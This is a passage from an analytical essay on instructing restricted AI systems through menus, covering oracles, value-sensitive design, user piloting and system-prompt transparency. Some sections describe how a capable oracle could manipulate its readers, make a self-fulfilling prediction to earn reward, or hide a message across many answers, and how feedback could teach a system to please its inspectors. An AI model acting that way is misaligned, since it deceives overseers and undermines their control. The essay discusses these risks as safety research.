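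Other traces are harder to list. Real molecules move, but the archive mostly shows them in a single frozen pose, and AlphaFold 3 also predicts static structures. Cereblon, a protein that several cancer drugs act on, is open when nothing is attached to it and closed when a drug is. AlphaFold 3 predicts the closed form in both cases, and its developers do not explain why. Drug research may have supplied more examples of the closed form, but the error could equally have come from the model's design.

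These traces reflect what scientists study and how they work. They could make a model less accurate, and someone who examined the model closely might infer a good deal about twenty-first-century medicine from what it does well. But they would not help the model predict which wrong structure a tired biologist would accept.

### Whether a useful system can avoid modelling people

Readers who discussed *Thoughts on Human Models* disagreed about whether this kind of ignorance is achievable or worth much. One critic argued that an AI system could do an enormous number of things, and that each bit of information about what people want halves the possibilities. It takes a great many bits to arrive at the behaviour we want. A system will be much less useful without those bits, but if it has them and interprets them correctly, it understands people well.

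The critic applied this to the safety methods that Kumar and Garrabrant had listed as free of human models, such as measures that discourage side effects, and argued that these methods appear to do without human models only because they aim at safety alone. An instruction to avoid large side effects contains a few bits of information about what humans want, and a system that relied on those bits alone might never do anything. The critic also doubted that competing developers would accept less useful systems. Ostarkov and colleagues' chemistry results give this doubt some support, since a general model trained on human text beat the specialists on five of six tasks.

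AlphaFold is a partial counterexample. It has been extremely useful, and its developers did not have to put much information about human wishes into it. They wanted predictions to match measured structures, and the rest of the information came from the measurements. Users add more with each request by choosing a protein. The critic's argument is much stronger where nobody can measure success. Another reader pointed out that a transit system is an unusually easy case, because travel time and reliability are good indicators of its quality. No such short list of measures exists for human values in general. Even for transit, it is hard to decide how many minutes of travel time a wealthy suburb should give up so that a poor one can have a bus.

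Another objection was that any practical set of concepts is implicitly human. The critic who raised it suggested that perhaps only quantum field theory is free of human concerns, and was unsure even of that. A measure of side effects, for example, has to ignore most changes in the world, such as the movement of individual air molecules, and count a few, such as a broken vase. Which changes it counts reflects what people value. The critic also feared that developers who try hard to remove human models would remove only the explicit ones, leaving implicit ones that are harder to find and understand.

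Menus can contain human assumptions that are hard to notice. The option "fewest changes" counts a walk across a platform and a climb up two staircases as one change each, though the label sounds like a plain fact about routes. Someone chose this level of detail, probably without realizing it was a choice. Another reader expected people to be so bad at noticing such assumptions that a developer who believed a system was free of human models would more likely be wrong than right.

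A defender of the essay replied that the aim was to avoid particular hazards, such as a system that manipulates or deceives its operators. The defender argued that if a definition of "human-independent" allows only fundamental physics, it is the wrong definition, and developers should go back to the hazards that first worried them. The defender admitted that nobody yet knew how to specify which subjects a system may think about. The critic answered that redefining the goal does not remove the tension, because a system that works with people has to take some account of them.

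The defender is right about the aim, because the reasons for avoiding human models all concern what a system might do with them, and the concept of a train or a ligand doesn't help a system deceive anyone. But the critic's warning about hidden models still applies to the method, because a developer who removes the obvious human data has no simple way to confirm that this also removed the dangerous knowledge.

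### The best case for menus

There is a reasonable case for using menus to instruct a restricted AI, though no published author seems to have made it in full. A system that takes its instructions from a menu doesn't need to learn English from human writing. The menu also hides the user's mood, education and expertise, which a typed paragraph would partly reveal, because the system receives only the user's choice. Developers can also replace each label, such as "least walking", with an arbitrary number so that the system never receives the words.

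A menu is also easy to inspect. Before the system goes into use, an auditor could try all 1,024 requests that the five-field form described earlier allows, which nobody could do with free entry. Because a menu is short and public, outsiders can argue about what it leaves out much more easily than about assumptions spread through a large collection of text.

These advantages are real, but they concern only the request. They depend on the developers also keeping human text and human ratings out of the system's training, which a menu cannot ensure. Users may also find the menu too limiting. The obvious remedy today is a chatbot that turns plain English into menu choices, but that would bring back a system full of human models, which Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal rules out.

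Their essay raises another difficulty for menus. They thought developers should model humans very well if modelling them is a good idea, and not at all if it is a bad one. A system trained on menu choices models humans badly, because its picture of its users includes only what the form's author thought to ask. That picture may be too crude to make the system helpful. It may also be too crude to make the system dangerous, but that depends on what else the system learns from.

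### A menu of answers

Some safety researchers would restrict the AI, rather than the user, to a menu of choices. In AI safety, an oracle is a system that only answers questions. Kumar and Garrabrant count some versions of it among the approaches that do not rely on models of humans. The worry is that a very capable oracle could write answers that manipulate its readers. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in the field, has proposed an oracle that must choose each answer from a short list written in advance.

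If the list has eight entries, each answer conveys at most three bits, whereas a page of free text could convey thousands. The oracle cannot add a persuasive argument, a threat or computer code. In Kumar and Garrabrant's transit example, the metrics and arguments that come with each design could mislead the engineers. An oracle that can answer only "build design A" or "build design B" has far less to mislead them with, and they have far less to check.

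A menu of requests limits what people tell the system, so it is useful only if the system is otherwise ignorant of them. A developer who doubts they can keep the system ignorant should therefore prefer a menu of answers, which limits what the system can tell people and gives some protection even if it understands them very well.

The number of bits in an answer does not measure the harm it can do, however. Suppose officials ask an oracle which of four banks will fail first, which it can answer in two bits, and publish the answer. Customers of the named bank may rush to withdraw their money, and the prediction comes true because the oracle made it. If the oracle is rewarded for correct predictions, it has an incentive to name whichever bank is easiest to ruin. Limiting it to four possible answers makes a very bad outcome less likely but does not prevent one. Armstrong's other design addresses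 the problem more directly by rewarding the oracle only when nobody reads its answer.

An oracle could also spread a short message across many answers if it could plan across questions. A thousand questions with eight possible answers each would let it send up to 3,000 bits. Armstrong's design therefore treats each question as a separate episode, with a reward that depends on that episode alone.

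AlphaFold produces the coordinates of thousands of atoms rather than choosing from a list of answers. But it is hard to persuade anyone with atomic coordinates, so the form of an output may matter as much as its length. The part most likely to sway a reader is probably the colouring that shows how confident the model is in each region. The model learned to assign those confidence scores by comparing its predictions with measured structures.

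### Knowing the categories and predicting the people

The disagreement over implicit human models is easier to settle if "human model" is not used for everything from a category to a theory of psychology. A system could learn several things from contact with people, and each needs different data.

| What a system might learn | What could teach it | An example |
|---|---|---|
| The categories that its designers use | The menu alone | Ligands come in a fixed set of codes |
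| What people tend to ask for | Records of requests | Most passengers keep the fastest route |
| Which outputs people accept | Ratings, or many rounds of inspection and repair | Users give hearts to warm goodbyes |
| How to change what people do | Records of how people act after seeing its outputs | Passengers avoid a line once the planner calls it busy |

Only the items in the last two rows threaten an audit or make manipulation easier. One reader of Kumar and Garrabrant's essay made a similar point about their claim that modelling people is close to manipulating them. The reader imagined a police analyst who trains a simple statistical model to predict which crimes detectives will solve. The model contains information about human behaviour, but nobody would expect it to start planning a crime that detectives couldn't solve, because it predicts a single number and has no way to act.

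The example represents simple models fairly but is less reassuring about powerful ones. What a system is rewarded for matters as much as what it has learned, because a system that searches widely for a high score will use whatever information raises it. Even a rough idea of what people approve of is useful to such a system if its score depends on human approval, but not if its score depends on measured travel times.

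This makes feedback more dangerous than requests. A record of feedback shows how people reacted to each output, which is what a system would need to learn how to please its inspectors. A record of requests shows only what people chose from a menu. AlphaFold Server's results page has a link for comments on the predicted structure. There is no sign that DeepMind trains on these comments. If it did, a model that had learned only from molecules would begin to learn what biologists find convincing, even though the request form had stayed the same.

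### What a test would measure

Nobody seems to have tested whether a menu keeps a restricted system ignorant of people in the way that matters. A test could use a simulated city, where software can work out how well any transit design performs without asking anyone's opinion. Researchers would train four copies of the same design system:

- one on the simulator alone
- one that also learns from requests made through a menu
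- one that also learns from requests in free text
- one that also learns from menu requests and from people's ratings of its designs

Human inspectors would then judge designs from all four systems without knowing which had made them. The main result would be the share of bad designs that pass. By the usual statistical standards, the researchers would need about 200 bad designs from each system to have an 80 per cent chance of telling a pass rate of 20 per cent from one of 10 per cent. They should repeat the training with a second menu, written by someone with different ideas about passengers, to find out how much the results depend on the menu's author.

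They could also train a separate program to identify, from each system's internal state, which menu it had learned from. This would probably succeed for the systems trained on requests, because the requests differ. The program could easily identify the menu even if bad designs passed no more often than with the first system. In that case, people who regard every human category as a human model would say that the menu had failed, but people who want to avoid particular hazards would have good reason to keep using it.

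## Value-sensitive design and other ways to revise a menu

A developer who instructs a restricted AI through a menu still has to decide what goes on it. One method for deciding is value-sensitive design, in which designers identify the values of everyone a technology affects and consider them throughout the work. Batya Friedman, who had classified bias in computer systems with Helen Nissenbaum, began developing the method in the 1990s. Simpler remedies for a narrow menu include adding a text box and asking users what they want before writing the list.

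### Three kinds of investigation

Friedman, Kahn and Borning set out the method in full in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* (2006). They define a value as anything that a person or group considers important in life, and they divide design work into three kinds of investigation. In a conceptual investigation, designers work out whom the technology affects, which values are at stake and what those values mean. In an empirical investigation, they study people through interviews, surveys or experiments. In a technical investigation, they examine how features of a technology help or hinder a value, or design new features to support it. Designers repeat all three, because what they learn from one often changes the others.

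Direct stakeholders use a system or its output, while indirect stakeholders are affected without using it. Kahn, Friedman and their colleagues tested a large screen that gave office workers a live view of the plaza outside. The workers were direct stakeholders, and the people the camera filmed crossing the plaza were indirect stakeholders. The researchers surveyed 750 of these passers-by and found that more women than men were concerned about their privacy. A survey of a journey planner's passengers would not reach its indirect stakeholders, such as residents of a quiet street that it turns into a shortcut to the station.

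### Consent to browser cookies

One of the first projects to use the method concerned cookies, the small files that websites store on visitors' computers, often to recognise returning visitors. Friedman, the computer scientist Edward Felten and others began with the value of informed consent and drew on ethical guidelines for research on human subjects to identify five conditions for it. People must receive accurate information about likely benefits and harms, understand it, be capable of deciding, decide without coercion, and have a clear chance to accept or decline.

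The team then used these conditions to assess how Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer had handled cookies from 1995 to 1999. Both browsers had come to give users more information and more options, but neither explained the possible harms and benefits of a particular cookie. By default, both still accepted every cookie without notifying the user. Internet Explorer users who wanted to refuse cookies from third parties, meaning companies other than the site they were visiting, had to decline them one at a time.

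Next, the team modified the Mozilla browser so that a sidebar showed each cookie as a website set it, with third-party cookies in red and the rest in green. Clicking an entry opened a tool for managing that cookie. While trying out early versions, the team realised that it needed a sixth condition, minimal distraction. People who face constant requests for consent, such as cookie pop-ups, may stop reading them and accept or refuse by habit.

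These trials helped the team improve the design during development. The project shows that designers can turn a philosophical analysis into changes on a screen, and that building something can expose a gap in the analysis. But Friedman and colleagues do not report whether people using the modified browser understood cookies better, or refused more of them, than people using an ordinary one, so the project doesn't show that users ended up better off.

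### Whose values count

The 2006 overview gives designers a set of options in the form of a table of thirteen values that often matter in system design, including privacy, trust, courtesy and environmental sustainability. In 2009, Christopher Le Dantec, Erika Poole and Susan Wyche objected that researchers who start from such a list may find the values on it and miss what people actually care about. They wanted researchers to begin with fieldwork instead.

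Friedman and her co-authors had already described the table as a prompt for thinking and "definitely not" a complete list. They had also advised interviewers to ask people about everyday situations and follow up with "Why?" This answers the objection well if people who use the list follow the advice. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, asked 109 people to rate a nearly identical list of thirteen values for the design of AI systems. On average, people rated every value at least moderately important, with privacy first and environmental sustainability last. They could explain their answers in their own words, but the ratings do not show how many would have mentioned courtesy without seeing it on the list, or whether some cared most about a value that was not listed.

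The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits argued in 2011 that value-sensitive design needs an ethical theory to say which values designers should support. Friedman and her co-authors accept that facts about what people value don't settle what is right. Brey (2009) classifies the method as an approach within computer science, not ethics. Suppose many passengers ask TfL for routes that avoid a hostel for homeless people. Designers using the method can record the request, count the hostel's residents as indirect stakeholders and define the values on each side, but they still have to decide whether to offer the option.

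A later project, UrbanSim, suggests a partial reply. The software predicts how a city region will develop over twenty years or more under different policies. Its designers committed themselves to supporting fairness, accountability and democracy. They left other values to users, who might care about affordable housing, property rights or short commutes and could choose measures to match. This is a sensible way to handle disagreement, because work can start before the disagreement is resolved. But the commitment to fairness and democracy is itself an ethical judgment, and Manders-Huits is right that the method does not justify it. Still, designers who disagree about moral theory can often agree on whom to consult.

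Alan Borning, who helped develop the method and co-wrote the 2006 overview, later criticised it with Michael Muller in *Next steps for value sensitive design* (2012). They argued that its supporters claimed too much for it and so discouraged others from adopting it. They wanted more cautious claims about universal values, more context for lists of values, and published reports that gave participants a stronger voice and made the researchers' own voice clearer. When a report states that "stakeholders value privacy", readers may not be able to tell whether this summarises fifteen interviews or expresses the researcher's opinion.

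Later guidance responds to some of this. In *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, Friedman, Hendry and Borning collected fourteen methods, and their advice includes having designers state their own stance. This makes it clearer whose views are being expressed but gives participants no power over the result. Friedman, Harbers and colleagues (2021) admit in *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop* that projects using the method had not directly addressed power. In the migraine project's fieldwork, patients similarly influenced the questions on the menus but could not overrule the doctors' answers.

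There is also little evidence that the method works. In the same article, Friedman and colleagues describe the early projects as proof of concept, meant to show that designers could work explicitly with values. They list comparison with standard design processes as one way to evaluate the method, and ask for a collection of failed projects as well as successful ones. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published such a comparison for an AI system.

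A fair comparison would have to give both groups of designers the same time with users, since any method might look good beside one with no user research. Several teams could write a menu for the same journey planner, half of them using value-sensitive design. Passengers who had seen none of the menus would then write down what they wanted from a journey, and the researchers would count how many of these wants each menu covered. The researchers would also need to ask the residents of the quiet street what they wanted.

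### Asking before writing the list

Designers who don't adopt a whole method can still ask a few users an open question and write the options from their answers. How many users they need depends on how often people mention a want without prompting. If a share *p* of users would mention it, the chance that nobody in a pilot group of *n* people does so is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

A pilot needs 59 people to reduce this chance to 5 per cent for a want that one user in twenty would mention, and 299 for a want that only one in a hundred would mention. In the Schuman and Scott experiment described earlier, roughly one person in a hundred mentioned public schools, though about a third chose them from a list. A pilot with 100 people would have missed them more than a third of the time.

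Piloting therefore finds common wants that people can easily put into words, but is much worse at finding wants that people recognise only when they see them. Designers can partly make up for this by showing users a draft and asking what they would change. A study from September 2026 suggests the draft's appearance matters.

In *Elicitive User Interfaces*, Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied interfaces that an AI system generates on request. They showed ten people interfaces that Anthropic's Claude had made for learning about credit scores, drafting a cover letter and planning an event. When asked what they would change, the participants made 332 requests. They often disagreed about the same item. For example, one wanted to click on a budget pie chart for more detail, another wanted a plain list instead, and a third wanted no chart.

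The researchers had asked participants for changes, and people tend to answer the question put to them, so the total of 332 does not measure dissatisfaction. The participants' reasons for not normally asking for changes are more informative. One said that shadows and rounded corners made the interface look like a finished product, so it did not occur to him that he could change it. He thought plain boxes would have had the opposite effect. Others worried that the AI would redesign the whole page when they wanted to change only one part.

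Kim and colleagues then built a program called Ditto, which marks places where an interface could have been different. It might show a rough sketch before producing the full version, or attach a list of alternatives to a chart. Twelve people used it for three tasks each and responded to 139 of the 330 marks they saw, or 42 per cent. They responded to 47 per cent of the rough sketches, the second-highest rate of any technique. They also rated the origin of 169 preferences and said that 63 per cent had come from seeing a mark and were not already on their minds.

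These results support showing people a rough draft, but they don't prove that a polished appearance discourages requests. Nobody randomly assigned people to rough and polished versions of the same interface, so the evidence comes mostly from participants' descriptions of their own reactions. Kim and colleagues also didn't compare Ditto with an ordinary interface or test whether the changes helped people with their tasks.

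Ditto may also have created some of the preferences it recorded. When people expressed a preference through a mark, they picked one of the program's alternatives 79 per cent of the time. These alternatives were also a menu, written by an AI model. People showed no sign of choosing the same kind of design again in later tasks, although the researchers had only six pairs of choices to compare. To find out whether a preference existed before the prompt, they would have needed to ask people what they wanted before showing them anything.

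### Text boxes and failed searches

A text box beside a menu lets users ask for what the list leaves out, but many won't use it. Ditto always had a box where people could type any request. Participants made 54 requests this way, but the researchers identified eleven other things that people had wanted and never asked for. One participant thought three tabs should be merged but was "too lazy to edit that". Others did not know a change was possible or doubted the program could make it.

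The position of the box probably matters. Pew's voters rarely named an issue outside the five they had just heard, so a box at the end of a list will mostly collect complaints from people for whom the list is plainly wrong. Putting the open question first would collect more, but it would slow everyone down. A designer could compromise by asking it first of one user in fifty and giving the rest the ordinary form. With 10,000 users a day, this would bring in 200 answers daily.

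Designers can also record what users tried to do and could not. If AlphaFold Server let chemists search for a molecule by name, it could store the names that had no match. A journey planner could store searches for words like "quiet" that it couldn't match. Recording failed searches requires no extra effort from users and shows what they wanted at the time. But the record includes only people who thought a search might work. A chemist who knows that the server doesn't accept new drugs will go elsewhere and leave no record.

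Even a good record is useful only if someone acts on it. UrbanSim's developers published the feature requests they received, along with bug reports and their own plans, so outsiders could see which requests they had left unanswered. This is harder to see when a company keeps its list of complaints private.

The wording of new options is also worth testing, since users of the prototype AI feedback form misread "unsafe" in a way its designers had not expected. None of these steps is expensive compared with building the software, and together they would give designers much more information than a count of people who ticked "other".

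### Publishing the choices that users cannot see

Some design choices never appear on a menu. Most chatbots, for example, follow a system prompt, a set of instructions written by the developer or the company running the chatbot. These instructions take priority over the user's requests and may specify the chatbot's role, tone, tools and limits. Many companies keep these instructions secret and tell the model not to reveal them.

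In April 2026, Neumann and colleagues published an analysis of 1,309 system prompts, some released by companies and others collected or extracted by users. They sorted the contents into seven topics, such as safety, communication style and the AI's role, and surveyed 109 people about them. Among respondents, 89 per cent wanted to see system prompts in at least some situations. Most accepted that openness carries risks, and 73 per cent thought security was a valid argument against it. Asked what they would like to see, 27 per cent chose the full text and 23 per cent a summary.

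About 79 per cent also wanted some control over the prompts, but only 8 per cent wanted to edit them without restriction. More people wanted to set their own preferences (20 per cent), choose from ready-made versions (15 per cent) or let the prompt adapt to them automatically (14 per cent). Some said they did not trust themselves to rewrite a prompt without making the system worse. Ready-made versions are another menu, so most of these people were asking for a better set of choices rather than an end to fixed choices.

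Stated wishes like these are weak evidence of what people would do. Respondents could say yes to transparency without giving anything up, and the researchers had just explained what system prompts are and shown examples. The low figure for unrestricted editing is more persuasive, because people turned it down even though they could have chosen it just as easily.

Publication can be useful even if few users read what is published, because journalists and researchers can notice changes on behalf of everyone else. xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, put some of its system prompts online, so anyone could see that on 9 July 2025 it deleted an instruction about making politically incorrect claims, and that it added a similar one three days later.

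The same approach would work for ordinary menus. TfL could publish a short list of options it had considered and left out, with a reason for each. Passengers could then see whether an option was missing because TfL had no data on street lighting, for instance, or because few people had asked for it. An organisation might give only its more respectable reasons, but outsiders could at least check them. If a city published a map of its street lights, TfL would have to give a different reason or add the option.

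Users sometimes change an interface without its owner's help. Amazon Mechanical Turk is a website where people do small online jobs for pay, and Turkopticon is a browser add-on that adds workers' reviews of employers to the site. Delft Design for Values (2024), a research institute, cites it as a case where design gave users a say in a technology already in use. The workers did not need Amazon to agree that the site lacked something, but they could only add information to the pages they saw. An add-on for AlphaFold Server could not make it accept a new drug, because the restriction is on Google's servers.

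### Translating free text for a restricted AI

Most of these remedies have a drawback for an AI system that is meant to know little about people. Open answers, text boxes and failed searches reveal wants that a menu omits, but they also expose the system to ordinary language, which the menu was meant to prevent.

One way round this is the translation by people that Kumar and Garrabrant allow. The table compares it with the alternatives.

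| How a request reaches the restricted system | Can users ask for something new? | What the system receives | Who interprets the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed menu | No | A code | The menu's author, in advance |
| Free text sent directly | Yes | Human writing | The system itself |
| Free text translated by staff | Yes, if the domain's terms can express it | Codes or measurements | The translator |
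| Free text translated by a chatbot | Yes, if the domain's terms can express it | Codes or measurements | The chatbot |

Suppose a passenger writes, "I hate walking home along the canal at night." A translator might turn this into a minimum level of street lighting after sunset, a minimum number of open shops along the route, or a minimum distance from water. The restricted system would receive only the measurement, not the sentence. But each translation rests on a different guess about why the passenger dislikes the canal, so the translator now makes the assumption that the menu's author made before.

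Translators can at least check their guesses, while the author of a menu usually can't check with each user. Two translators could work on the same request separately and compare results. If they disagreed, they could show the passenger two routes, one better lit and one busier, and ask which was closer to what the passenger meant. The passenger's answer would go to the translators, not to the system.

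UrbanSim's designers did similar work when they turned broad concerns into measures. Some people cared about walkable neighbourhoods, but the scale that was good enough for modelling car travel was too coarse for walking, so the designers needed a finer map. Turning a concern into a measure can therefore require changes to the system as well as to the request. The designers also stored results in a database so that they could add new measures without rewriting the simulation.

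UrbanSim includes models of people, since it simulates households, businesses and property developers, but its designers could check it without asking whether planners liked its forecasts. They started it with data from 1980 for the area around Eugene and Springfield in Oregon, ran it to 1994, and compared the predicted locations of jobs with the real ones. The correlation was 0.917, allowing for errors of one 150-metre square.

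Using human translators can take a lot of staff time. If a planner received 1,000 written requests a day and each took five minutes, translation would take about 83 hours, the full-time work of eleven people. But many requests would express the same want, so staff could add a menu option for each want instead of translating each request. If the 1,000 requests contained forty different wants and each new option took two hours to create, the work would take 80 hours once instead of 83 hours every day. Rare wants would still go unmet, and users would have to wait for new options. For a system that designs one transit network a year, staff would have time to translate every request individually.

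A chatbot would be much cheaper, but it would bring back human models and determine what each request meant. Developers would have to trust it not to favour translations that pleased users over accurate ones.

Human translators could cause a similar problem. A translator who keeps adjusting the lighting requirement until a design looks right is selecting for pleasing designs, as engineers can when they repair rejected designs. Staff can reduce this risk by settling the measurements before they see any designs, and by having someone who didn't work on the translation inspect the result.
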